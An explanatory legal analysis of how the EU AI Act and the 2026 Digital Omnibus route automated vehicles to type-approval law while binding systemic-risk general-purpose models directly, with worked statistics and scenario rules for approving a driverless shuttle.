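# Automated vehicles and systemic-risk general-purpose models under the EU AI Act

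## The two kinds of AI and the law that covers both

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers products as different as a driverless shuttle bus and a frontier language model of the kind behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Before a company can sell the shuttle in the EU, a public authority must certify that this type of vehicle meets technical rules for vehicles. A company can release the language model without prior approval, but if the model is among the most capable, the company must assess and reduce the "systemic risk" it poses. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models, can fine a company that fails to do so.

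The shuttle's maker does not have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI directly, even though the Act classes the shuttle's driving system as high-risk. Article 2(2) exempts vehicles from nearly all of the Act and leaves the substantive requirements to vehicle law. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first amendment of the Act, confirms in a recital (one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law) that AI systems in such products are "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act. The Act does directly bind the language model's provider, although the model is not labelled high-risk.

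### The structure of the Act

The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its research service last updated in October 2026. Four of the Act's thirteen chapters contain most of what a developer must do or avoid.

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine practices banned under Chapter II, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The newest ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026.

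Chapter III covers high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, and that product must undergo third-party assessment. A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists such uses, including sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit. Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

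Chapter IV adds transparency duties. For instance, providers of systems that generate images or text must mark the output as artificial. The Act attaches almost no duties to a system outside all these groups, such as a spam filter.

Chapter V, on general-purpose AI models, is separate from these risk levels. It was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal; the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, added it during negotiations. It imposes some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and more on providers of models with systemic risk. The main criterion for identifying those models is training compute, with systemic risk presumed above 10^25 floating-point operations.

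### Systems and models

The distinction between an AI system and an AI model is important here. *Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's online text, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The shuttle's driving system easily fits this definition because it takes in sensor data and its outputs move a vehicle. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems.

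JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI*, a commentary for lawyers, notes that the Act does not define "AI model" as such. Under *Recital 97*, models are essential components of AI systems, but a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. On this reading, the trained network that outside developers access through a programming interface is a model, and the chatbot with its text box is a system.

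The bar for counting as a system is low. The European Commission concludes that an AI agent (roughly, AI that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as a system, because it usually has some form of interface. Both sets of rules then apply. The Commission says "typically" because "AI agent" has no legal definition and people use the term for quite different things.

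Companies can have an interest in where the line falls. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the case of Clearview AI, a US company that trained a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. Regulators argued that the system violated privacy rights. Clearview answered that the recognition algorithm was a neutral piece of technology because it and the database of facial data were separate components. The company kept operating in most of the US, but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Differences in privacy law mainly explain that outcome, as the paper acknowledges, so the case is weak evidence for how a court would read the AI Act. Still, it suggests what a company might gain by arguing that it makes only a component.

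The line determines who has which duties under the AI Act, and when those duties begin. A model provider's duties begin when it places the model on the EU market, whether as a download, through a programming interface or on a physical medium. If a company builds its own general-purpose model into a product and sells it, the model also counts as placed on the market under Recital 97, and the company must meet the duties for both the model and the product. Purely internal use of a company's own model is exempt if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always remain subject to the relevant obligations, even when used only internally.

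The shuttle also contains models, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images. A network that does only this is not general enough to meet the definition of a general-purpose model, so Chapter V does not apply to it. It is legally part of the driving system.

### Two traditions of product law

The special treatment of vehicles stems from how the EU regulates goods generally. The Commission's manual, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), distinguishes an "Old Approach" from a "New Approach". Under the Old Approach, according to SIQ (2022), a Slovenian certification body, legislation contains all the necessary technical and administrative requirements in detail. The New Approach, which dates from 1985, limits legislation to "essential requirements" and leaves the technical detail to European harmonised standards.

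Cars, aircraft and trains belong to the older tradition. The central procedure for cars is type-approval. Before sale, a manufacturer presents a type of vehicle, system or component to a public authority, which certifies that the type meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer can then build and sell any number of units of that type.

Toys, lifts and medical devices belong to the newer tradition. Roughly speaking, the law on toys requires a toy to be safe and leaves details such as the thickness of the plastic to a harmonised standard. One of the European standards bodies writes the standard at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product which follows the standard complies with the law. Often the manufacturer may assess the product itself and affix the CE mark. For riskier products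 it must bring in a notified body, an independent testing organisation designated by a national authority.

The AI Act is a New Approach law in form, with general requirements that standards are supposed to make concrete, but so far they mostly have not. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's guide. One harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in preparation. A developer who wants to know how accurate or robust a system must be therefore has little guidance beyond the Act's general wording.

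*Annex I* of the Act follows the division between the two traditions. Section A lists laws "based on the New Legislative Framework", the modernised version of the New Approach, and the high-risk requirements apply directly to products under those laws. Section B lists "other" product laws, including the regulations on motor vehicles, tractors, motorcycles, marine equipment, railways and civil aviation. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal explained that existing assessments of New Legislative Framework products could also check the AI requirements, which would avoid duplication. The Act "would not directly apply" to Old Approach products, such as those in aviation and cars.

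There is also a more political account, which is compatible with the first. *Impact of the EU's AI Act proposal on automated and autonomous vehicles*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the European carmakers' association had called for a "sectoral" and light-touch approach long before the proposal, and that the Commission followed such calls. But Section B also covers trains, ships' equipment and aviation, so lobbying by carmakers can hardly be the whole explanation.

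Since July 2026, Section A has no longer exactly matched the New Legislative Framework. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, although the 2021 memorandum had named machinery as a typical product under that framework.

The Act affects Section B products through later Commission legislation, which can be delegated or implementing acts. The Commission uses delegated acts to amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law. Either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act under the AI Act by objecting within three months, which can be extended by three more, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. The Commission uses implementing acts to set uniform conditions for applying a law without changing its text, usually under the oversight of a committee of national officials. Under *Recital 49* of the AI Act, when the Commission adopts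 relevant delegated or implementing acts under vehicle law, it is to take the high-risk requirements into account "without interfering with" the sector's existing procedures and authorities. Any effect of those requirements on a driverless shuttle would have to come through such acts.

### Systemic risk and acceptance criteria

Systemic risk is harder to picture than the risk that a shuttle hits someone. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk that meets three conditions. It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the products that other companies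 build on a model.

Recital 110 of the Act gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal or false content. According to the recital, these risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depend on factors such as misuse, the model's autonomy and its access to tools.

If a faulty software update made every shuttle in a fleet misjudge the distance to cyclists, people could die in several cities on the same day. This would still not be a systemic risk under the Act, because the danger does not come from the capabilities of a general-purpose model.

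The definition is loose apart from its tie to the capabilities of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. On a literal reading, a model that led the field in 2024 may no longer meet the test at the end of 2026. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act institutionalises uncertainty instead of resolving it and turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. The wording largely supports this view, since the definition doesn't specify how large an impact must be to count as "significant" or how widely it must spread to count as "at scale".

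Under either regime, some risk remains after all precautions, and somebody has to decide whether it is low enough. An acceptance criterion is the stated test for that decision. It can be a number, such as a maximum rate of fatal accidents per hour of driving, or a description, such as "no worse than a careful human driver". Article 3 defines risk in general as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so a complete criterion would have to cover both. The Act sets no numeric criterion for systemic risk, but providers can consult the 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary means of showing compliance.

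### Timeline

- 27 November 2019: the Parliament and the Council adopt Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 on the general safety of motor vehicles, which sets type-approval requirements.
- 21 April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 13 June 2024: the Parliament and the Council sign the Act, which enters into force on 1 August.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of general-purpose model providers begin to apply, for the time being without fines.
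- 8 July 2026: the Parliament and the Council sign the Digital Omnibus on AI, which enters into force on 27 July.
- 2 August 2026: enforcement against model providers begins, and the Commission can now fine them.
- 2 December 2027: the high-risk rules start to apply to the uses in Annex III.
- 2 August 2028: the high-risk rules start to apply to AI in Annex I products.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the dates in the last two entries, largely because of the missing standards, so commentary from before July 2026 gives earlier ones. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every change in the full text, which makes it convenient for checking older sources.

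The 2028 date matters less for vehicles than for lifts or medical devices. On that day, the classification rule in Article 6(1) starts to apply to driverless shuttles, but the requirements that go with it for those other products do not. The articles that amend the vehicle laws have applied since 27 July 2026, and they oblige the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account.

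## How the Act sends automated vehicles to type-approval law

The software that drives a shuttle has two main parts. Perception turns signals from cameras and other sensors into a picture of the surroundings, such as a cyclist ahead and a parked van on the right. Planning then chooses a path and a speed. Under Article 6(1), this software is high-risk if it is a safety component and the shuttle both falls under one of the laws in Annex I and must undergo third-party assessment.

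### Classifying the shuttle's software

The Digital Omnibus rewrote the definition of "safety component" in Article 3(14) because the legislators thought the old wording was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. A component now qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers persons or property. Under recital 7 of the Omnibus, the provider determines the intended purpose, and AI does not acquire a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product.

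Under Article 6(1b), a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component even if the new Article 6(1a) would otherwise exclude it. Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of such things as convenience, service efficiency and "automation". A shuttle maker might try to use this exclusion by describing its planner as a tool for moving passengers between stops, but the planner would still be a safety component because it could kill a cyclist it overlooked. The exclusion still covers software such as a program that adjusts the cabin temperature or predicts how many passengers will be waiting at each stop.

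The relevant vehicle laws are the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which sets the general framework for type-approval, and *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which deals with safety. Both are listed in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The shuttle fits the safety regulation's definition of a "fully automated vehicle", which moves autonomously without any driver supervision. The framework regulation applies to passenger and goods vehicles for public roads, and defines a motor vehicle as having at least four wheels and a maximum design speed above 25 km/h. A slow shuttle for a pedestrian zone could fall outside this definition, and its maker would then have to look at other product laws.

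Type-approval meets the condition on third-party assessment, since a national authority certifies the vehicle. The authority can designate a "technical service", an outside testing organisation, to carry out the tests. Under Article 6(1c), also new in 2026, assessments that concern only risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, do not count. Vehicle approval is largely about safety, so this exclusion does not help the shuttle maker. The condition is less clearly met for a shuttle that runs mainly inside an airport. Its maker may apply for type-approval under the framework regulation but does not have to, so it is doubtful that the law "requires" a third-party assessment.

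The shuttle's driving software is high-risk, although a literal reading of the Act could suggest otherwise. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act defines "conformity assessment" as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils the Act's own high-risk requirements, and type-approval is a different process. But on that reading almost no vehicle, train or aircraft could meet the condition for being high-risk, and most of Section B would be pointless, so the reading can hardly be right.

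### What Article 2(2) removes

The shuttle's high-risk status triggers the exemption in Article 2(2). Under that article, as amended, "only" Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk systems related to Section B products. Article 60a covers testing in real-world conditions. Articles 102 to 109 amend other product laws, Article 110 amends a directive on collective lawsuits by consumers, Article 111 covers systems already on the market, and Article 112 provides for reviews of the Act. If the shuttle's maker does not use Article 60a, these provisions require almost nothing of it.

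The following rules do not directly bind the maker or the operator of the driving software:

- the high-risk requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including those on risk management, data governance and human oversight;
- the duties of providers, such as running a quality management system and keeping logs, and those of deployers, the organisations that use the system;
- the Act's own conformity assessment;
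- post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents to the authorities under the Act;
- the Act's fines for breaching any of these rules.

The shuttle maker may have to do many similar things under vehicle law, which has its own technical requirements for automated driving. The approval authority can also refuse or withdraw the certificate the maker needs to sell the vehicle, which would harm the company more than most fines.

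Articles 57 to 59 cover regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision. The shuttle maker can use one under the AI Act only to the extent that vehicle law has already integrated the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### Prohibitions and transparency duties

Article 2(2) does not list the bans in Article 5 or the transparency duties in Article 50. Read literally, the provision applies "only" the articles it lists, so those bans and duties do not bind the driving software.

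The literal reading is open to doubt, because the list cannot be complete. It also omits Article 3, which gives the term "safety component" its meaning, and Article 76, on the supervision of tests, even though the Digital Omnibus added a sentence to Article 76 specifically for tests under Article 60a. It would also be strange to ban a practice as unacceptable everywhere except in cars and trains. But definitions and supervision rules only help to apply the articles on the list, whereas a ban is a rule in its own right. Despite these doubts, the literal reading is probably the stronger one.

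The dates make this reading even harder to accept. Article 6(1) starts to apply to Annex I products only on 2 August 2028. Until then, arguably, nobody can classify the shuttle's software as high-risk under that article, so the exemption cannot apply. The bans would then apply to the software now and stop applying in August 2028, and it is hard to believe that anyone intended that.

The answer matters little for the shuttle, because its driving software is unlikely to engage in social scoring. The exemption applies to the AI system, not the whole vehicle. If the shuttle has a separate voice assistant that answers questions about connections, a malfunction would endanger nobody, so the assistant is not a safety component and the transparency duties apply to it as usual.

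The question could matter more for a camera that monitors a bus driver. Article 5 bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Such a camera might warn a drowsy driver but also report the driver's moods to the employer. Under the literal reading, its maker could argue that the ban does not cover the camera because it is a safety component, though data protection law would still apply.

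### Dates and misleading summaries

Commentators disagree about whether the high-risk duties bind carmakers directly. During the negotiations, the VDA, the German car industry association, described vehicle type-approval in a position paper as "explicitly excluded" from the Act's framework. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) expects rules for the car industry to follow separately from the sector-neutral Act.

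Other summaries give the impression that the Act's high-risk obligations apply directly to vehicles. *AI Act and the Auto Sector*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, concludes that much automotive AI will be high-risk, "creating many regulatory obligations on the providers". Automotive IQ's *EU AI Act Explained for Automotive* lists the high-risk obligations, including risk management, data governance and human oversight, under a heading about what changes for vehicle safety. *AI governance for automotive from type approval to the EU AI Act*, by the software vendor Modulos, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for driving systems and tells companies to keep technical documentation, training data records and logs, but adds that these duties apply to vehicles through type-approval.

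Article 2(2) supports the VDA and Taylor Wessing. Squire Patton Boggs are right about the classification, but it does not make the direct obligations apply to the shuttle's driving software. Modulos's remark about type-approval is nearly correct, but the Act does not guarantee that the duties will apply to vehicles by August 2028 or in full.

Articles 102 to 110 have applied since 27 July 2026, two years before the high-risk rules for Annex I products apply in 2028. Those on vehicles bind only the Commission and can take effect before then. They refer to "safety components", a term from Article 3, rather than to high-risk systems under Article 6(1).

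The Act does not exempt carmakers as companies. Modulos correctly distinguishes the AI in a vehicle from standalone systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If a carmaker uses such software, the Act's high-risk rules apply directly from 2 December 2027.

### The duty to take the requirements "into account"

*Article 107* in the European Commission's online text adds a paragraph to the framework regulation on type-approval. The paragraph concerns delegated acts under Article 5(3) of that regulation, which the Commission uses to update the list of laws a vehicle must comply with. *Article 109* adds a similar paragraph to the safety regulation. This one concerns implementing acts under Article 11(2), in which the Commission sets procedures and technical specifications for automated vehicles. These specifications cover the systems that replace the driver's control and those that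 provide the vehicle with information about its surroundings, so rules on perception and planning software would naturally belong there.

Under both articles, when such an act concerns AI systems that are safety components, "the requirements set out in Chapter III, Section 2" of the AI Act "shall be taken into account". Section 2 consists of Articles 8 to 15, so the duty does not cover the rules on the provider's quality management system, monitoring products after sale or reporting serious incidents, which are elsewhere in the Act.

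*Chapter XIII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's presentation of the Act's final provisions, includes parallel clauses for tractors, motorcycles, ships' equipment and trains. They use almost the same words as the vehicle clause, so that clause wasn't a special bargain about cars.

The Commission must consider the requirements, but neither article obliges it to copy them into vehicle law, to reach a particular level of protection or to act by a particular date. If the Commission ignored the requirements, the Court of Justice could presumably annul the resulting act. It would be much harder to win a case against an act that addressed a requirement such as data governance, but only briefly and vaguely.

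The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, and the Commission must adopt rules for machinery that ensure the AI requirements "are reflected" and that apply by 2 August 2028. This duty is stronger than the one for vehicles. The legislators evidently knew how to write a stronger duty, but they left the vehicle clause unchanged. Recital 27 states that the sectoral acts "will, in due course, incorporate" corresponding requirements, but it sets no deadline, and a recital cannot create an obligation that the articles lack.

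The duty also arises only when the Commission adopts a new act of the right kind. The Commission adopted the main act on driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in August 2022, almost two years before the AI Act. It amended that act in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a few months before Article 109 began to apply. According to the recitals reproduced on the Norwegian site Europalov, the amendment was needed to accommodate automated valet parking and to align with international vehicle rules. The Commission could have considered the AI Act on both occasions, but no clause required it to. The duty will first affect these rules when the Commission next revises them, and no article sets a deadline for that.

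### UN vehicle regulations

Much of European vehicle law comes from the United Nations. Governments negotiate UN Regulations in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, and the EU then takes many of them into its own type-approval system. In June 2026 the World Forum adopted a new regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, it covers passenger and goods vehicles as well as some light four-wheelers.

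Whether the Commission must take the AI requirements into account depends on how a UN Regulation enters EU law. The main routes, according to the text of the framework regulation and the safety regulation, are these:

| Route into EU law | Does the AI Act name it? |
|---|---|
| Delegated act under Article 5(3) of the framework regulation, updating its list of applicable laws | Yes, in Article 107 |
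| Delegated act under Article 57(2) of the framework regulation, making a UN Regulation compulsory | No |
| Delegated act under Article 4(3) or 4(6) of the safety regulation, updating its lists of UN Regulations | No |
| Implementing act under Article 11(2) of the safety regulation that refers to a UN Regulation | Yes, in Article 109 |

The narrow reading of the duty seems better, at least until the legislators amend the vehicle clause. The articles name particular powers, and the 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, makes it harder to treat the omissions as an oversight. The legislators decided that the original aviation clause did not fully cover the AI requirements, and the Omnibus added the same sentence to seven further articles of the aviation regulation, but it made no such correction for vehicles. One can still argue for a broader duty from Recital 49, which refers to "any relevant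 delegated or implementing acts" under the vehicle laws, since an act that brings in No. 185 would surely be relevant.

Even where the duty applies, it may come too late to change much. In 2026 an EU delegated act added driver assistance systems under UN Regulation No. 171 to the framework regulation's list, so that manufacturers could get approval for unlimited numbers of vehicles with these systems. The Commission can decide whether and when to admit a UN Regulation, but by then the World Forum has settled the regulation's text. The AI requirements can shape the text only if negotiators raise them at the UN, and neither Article 107 nor Article 109 mentions the position the EU takes there.

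### How the vehicle clause came about

The exclusion goes back to the Commission's April 2021 proposal. Draft Article 2(2) listed eight transport laws, including both vehicle regulations, and applied only the article on evaluation and review to high-risk AI under them. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission promised that later legislation under those laws would have to take the AI requirements into account. Draft recital 29 justified this arrangement in much the same terms as recital 49 does now, citing each sector's technical and regulatory features and its existing authorities.

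The Council in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023 both kept the exclusion in their negotiating positions, but replaced the list of eight laws with a reference to Section B of the annex. The final text of 2024 made Article 6(1) expressly applicable, so the driving software is now labelled high-risk. The words "taken into account" stayed the same throughout.

The car industry got the sectoral approach it had wanted, but its representatives still had concerns about the clause. The VDA, an industry association, supported the exclusion but warned that transferring the Act's requirements into vehicle law would take a lot of resources. The law firm Bird & Bird thought in 2023 that the Commission's duty had "the potential to hugely impact" the industry. The VDA had an interest in making future burdens look heavy, and Bird & Bird in having clients who worry about them, but both expected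 the clause to have consequences.

### Will the protections ever arrive?

The Act classifies driving software as high-risk but exempts it from the Act's direct duties. The obvious objection is that the replacement duties depend on acts that the Commission may adopt late or in weakened form.

The worry is greater for fundamental rights than for safety. The vehicle safety regulation already requires manufacturers to design vehicles to minimise the risk of injury to passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. Article 10 of the AI Act also requires providers to check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Suppose a shuttle recognises wheelchair users less reliably than other pedestrians. An approval authority could treat this as a safety defect if its tests included wheelchair users. But if the shuttle waited too long at crossings whenever a wheelchair user was nearby, and drove off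 without picking them up, there might be no risk of injury.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that one expert authority should judge the whole vehicle. The framework regulation makes the approval authority responsible for all aspects of type-approval, from the certificate to checks that production matches the approved type. A second assessment under the AI Act could require the manufacturer to prove the same braking behaviour twice, and two authorities could reach conflicting conclusions about it. Recital 4 of the Digital Omnibus raises a similar concern about overlaps, inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement. Defenders could add that carmakers, unlike the makers of some Section A products, cannot simply assess their own products, so exclusion from the Act does not mean light supervision.

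This reply is convincing about which authority should do the checking, but it doesn't justify so weak a duty. The Commission could put strong AI requirements into vehicle law and let the existing approval authorities check them, with no second certificate. The machinery clause works roughly this way, and it sets a deadline and a required level of protection. So people can oppose double certification without defending the wording "taken into account".

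### Testing on public roads under Article 60a

The Digital Omnibus added one provision that deals directly with Section B products. Under Article 60a, Member States may allow companies to test high-risk AI in these products in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, which could include public roads, to verify whether the AI meets Articles 8 to 15. Those articles do not bind the shuttle maker, but according to Recital 27, the reason for testing against them is that vehicle law is expected to contain corresponding requirements eventually.

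Member States do not have to allow such tests. A state that does must adopt a framework, alone or with other states, and notify the Commission before applying it. The framework must require a testing plan agreed between the company and the competent authority. It must also provide for governance, accountability and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The authorities responsible for products and for infrastructure must cooperate and remove practical obstacles, including procedural rules on access to physical public infrastructure. For example, a city might have to settle who may permit shuttle tests in a bus lane.

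Article 60a also applies most of the conditions in Article 60, which governs tests of other high-risk systems. These include a six-month limit, which can be extended once for another six months, and the informed consent of the people who take part. A pedestrian who crosses in front of the shuttle can't sign a consent form beforehand as passengers can, so national frameworks will have to settle whether the pedestrian "participates" in the test at all. Article 60a omits the condition that people can effectively reverse the system's decisions, which makes sense for a vehicle because nobody can reverse an emergency stop after the fact.

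How far vehicle law applies to tests is not entirely clear. Tests must comply with the applicable vehicle legislation, but Article 60a(6) sets its requirements aside "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". A Member State could read this as permission to waive any vehicle rule that hinders a test. A more cautious state would waive only rules that make testing impossible and keep those that make it slower or more expensive.

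The framework regulation also already allows manufacturers to apply for individual approval of a prototype that they use on the road, under their own responsibility, for a specific test programme. Recital 26 of the Omnibus leaves other EU and national rules on real-world testing in place, so a shuttle maker that already tests under such rules may have little reason to switch to Article 60a.

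## What an automated vehicle must show before approval

Before the shuttle goes on sale, its maker must convince a national approval authority that the driving system is free of "unreasonable risk". The European Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets out the procedure. It covers only the automated driving system (ADS), meaning the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a driver, within defined operating conditions. The rest of the shuttle, including its brakes and lights, needs approval under other parts of vehicle law.

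### Permitted uses and operating conditions

The 2022 regulation allows driverless vehicles three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, carrying them along a predefined route with a fixed start and end, and parking themselves (automated valet parking). It does not cover private cars that drive themselves wherever their owners want to go. It also excludes cars whose driver must take over when the system signals, because UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping covers them.

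The maker defines the operating conditions, called the operational design domain. For the shuttle, these might be daylight, no snow and at most 40 km/h on six kilometres of streets around a railway station. The system must recognise when it reaches the limits of these conditions. If it starts to snow, the shuttle must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². Narrow conditions make approval easier, because the later tests and comparisons all relate to them, but they also make the shuttle less useful.

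Approval alone does not allow the shuttle to operate on public roads. Member States can still regulate traffic and local transport services, and do not have to designate areas or routes for driverless vehicles. The system must also follow the traffic rules of the country where it operates, so the approval certificate lists the states and areas for which the maker has declared that the system complies with local rules. To expand from Hamburg to Lyon, a maker would at least have to ensure first that its system complies with French traffic law.

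### What counts as unreasonable risk

Article 2(28) of the European Commission's regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle". The comparison must use comparable transport services and situations within the operating conditions, so the maker cannot compare the shuttle with motorcycles. The shuttle must be at least as safe as a small bus with a human driver on the same streets, but it does not have to be safer.

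Under Annex III, the assessment must show that the system does not increase risk, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. This limits how far less danger in one situation can make up for more danger in another. Suppose the shuttle almost never runs into the car in front, but hits cyclists more often than human drivers do when turning right. It could pass the overall test and still fail the assessment because of the right turns.

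Annex II is less clear about which human driver the shuttle has to match. Under point 7.1.1, the manufacturer "shall define the acceptance criteria" for evaluating the remaining risk. It must take into account, where available, existing accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art. The text does not rank these sources. Accident data include the crashes of drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a manufacturer that relies on them gets an easier target than one that relies on careful drivers.

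The only number for the overall risk is in a footnote to point 7.1.1. It is an "indicative" criterion for bringing such systems to market of 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The figure is not binding. According to the footnote, it "could be considered", and the manufacturer may use other metrics and methods if it can demonstrate that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk. The binding parts are the duty to define acceptance criteria and the requirement that the vehicle be free of unreasonable risk. In practice, an authority may well ask a manufacturer to justify proposing a higher death rate, so the figure could still serve as a benchmark.

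A benchmark of 10^-7 deaths per hour would be rough. It counts only deaths, so a shuttle that often broke passengers' legs by braking too hard but never killed anyone would meet it. It also favours slow vehicles, since it allows about 1.7 deaths per billion kilometres at an average of 60 km/h, but about 6.7 at 15 km/h. For a slow shuttle, a rate per kilometre or per passenger trip might allow a fairer comparison with an ordinary bus.

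### What driving alone can prove

Suppose 1,500 shuttles each drive 4,000 hours a year, or about eleven hours a day. Together they drive 6 million hours a year. At exactly 10^-7 deaths per hour, the fleet would average 0.6 deaths a year.

A first year without a death would therefore prove little. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate r, the probability of no death in T hours is e^(-rT). A fleet that exactly meets the figure would have a 55% chance of a year without a death, and a fleet twice as dangerous would still have a 30% chance.

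To show with 95% confidence that the death rate r is below 10^-7 per hour, the maker needs enough hours T without a death that a fleet with a rate of 10^-7 would have had at most a 5% chance of having none. So e^(-rT) must be 0.05 or less at that rate, which requires rT to be at least 3.0 and T to be at least 30 million hours, or five years of driving by the fleet. If one person died during that time, the requirement would rise to about 47 million hours, or almost eight years.

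These figures assume a fleet of constant size. A maker that added another 1,500 shuttles every January would reach 30 million hours in the third year. But the authority has to decide on approval before the maker can collect those hours. Reaching 30 million hours with 50 test vehicles, each driving as many hours a year as a shuttle, would take 150 years.

Even a good system could fail such a test. A shuttle ten times safer than the figure requires would still have a 26% chance of at least one death in 30 million hours. The software would also change several times over those years, and hours driven with an old version are weaker evidence of a new version's safety. The maker can count more frequent events, such as injuries or near misses, but it then has to argue that fewer near misses also mean fewer deaths.

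Mileage is therefore useful evidence, but it is not sufficient for approval. The 2022 regulation combines it with scenarios that deliberately test rare, dangerous situations, and with a written argument that those scenarios cover what the shuttle will meet on its route.

### Nominal, critical and failure scenarios

The European Commission's regulation sorts scenarios into three groups. Nominal scenarios are ordinary situations on the shuttle's route, such as a cyclist riding ahead or a car changing lanes. Critical scenarios involve rare or difficult conditions, such as heavy rain, low sun that blinds a camera or a lost connection to the control centre. In failure scenarios, a component of the driving system or the vehicle breaks down.

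The regulation gives precise values for some scenarios. The shuttle must, at speeds up to 60 km/h, avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. If a parked van hides the person until the last moment, the shuttle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact.

The rule for vehicles that cut in shows how the regulation decides which collisions a system must prevent. It uses the time to collision, which is the time until the two vehicles would touch if neither changed its speed. The shuttle must avoid the collision if, at the moment of the cut-in, this time is longer than

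v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the relative speed, β the assumed maximum braking, ρ the time the system needs to start braking, and τ the time until the brakes reach full force. The regulation sets ρ at 0.1 seconds. For most vehicles it assumes 6 m/s² for β and 0.3 seconds for τ. If passengers stand or wear no seat belts, it assumes 2.4 m/s² and 0.12 seconds, since hard braking could throw them to the floor.

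If a car cuts in at a relative speed of 50 km/h, the threshold is 1.41 seconds (about 20 metres) for a shuttle with belted passengers and 3.05 seconds (about 42 metres) for one with standing passengers. If the car cuts in 30 metres ahead, the shuttle with belted passengers must avoid the collision, but the one with standing passengers is not required to. The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

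To avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists, the regulation assumes that the vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², even when passengers are standing. The risk that some passengers fall is evidently acceptable if the braking saves a person on the road. This fits another rule in Annex II, under which the system must not rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. If a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age.

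A manufacturer may deviate from these values if it documents its own assumptions, supports them with data from vehicles in service, and shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk. It must also develop scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations that the list does not cover. For instance, a shuttle that passes a school might need scenarios in which children run after a ball.

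### Simulation, tests and audit

A manufacturer can hardly stage ten thousand versions of a child running out between parked cars, so it will simulate most of them. The European Commission's regulation accepts simulation as evidence if the manufacturer shows that the results are credible. For example, it can compare when the simulated and real vehicles start to brake in the same situation. The manufacturer must also estimate how errors in the input data and the model affect the results, and leave larger safety margins where the uncertainty is greater.

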